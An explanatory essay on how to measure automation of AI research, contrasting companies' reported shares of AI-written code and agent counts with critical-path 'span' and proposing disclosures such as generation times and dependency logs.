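AI companies have begun to publish figures on automated research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reports that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, and Google reports using AI to varying degrees in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas.

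These figures measure who does the work, but they don't show whether that work was on the critical path. Even if AI wrote all the code and did all the thinking in the 20-round project, it would still take at least 100 days. Conversely, automating one small task that everyone is waiting for could save weeks while barely changing the share of work done by AI.

People still do some of the hardest tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If such a task lies on the critical path, adding more agents that also fail at it won't shorten the project. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation are still too small to trigger an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

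The number of agents and the overall speed-up don't measure the span either. Suppose two laboratories each run 30,000 agents at once. The first is working on the 20-round project, where AI has cut 140 days to 101. The second has 10,000 independent experiments that take a day each, but only enough chips to run 50 at a time, so it needs 200 days with or without the agents. Both would report 30,000 agents and a speed-up of less than two. But the first project has a span of about 100 days, while the second has a span of one day and could finish in a day with enough chips.

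Other disclosures would be more informative. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models from scratch and for the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much training runs and experiments slow progress, and how they divide spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. A laboratory could also log what each finished result had to wait for, and for how long. Its researchers could then draw the dependency graph of a completed project and calculate how much of the delay came from waiting for earlier results and how much from queues for chips or people.
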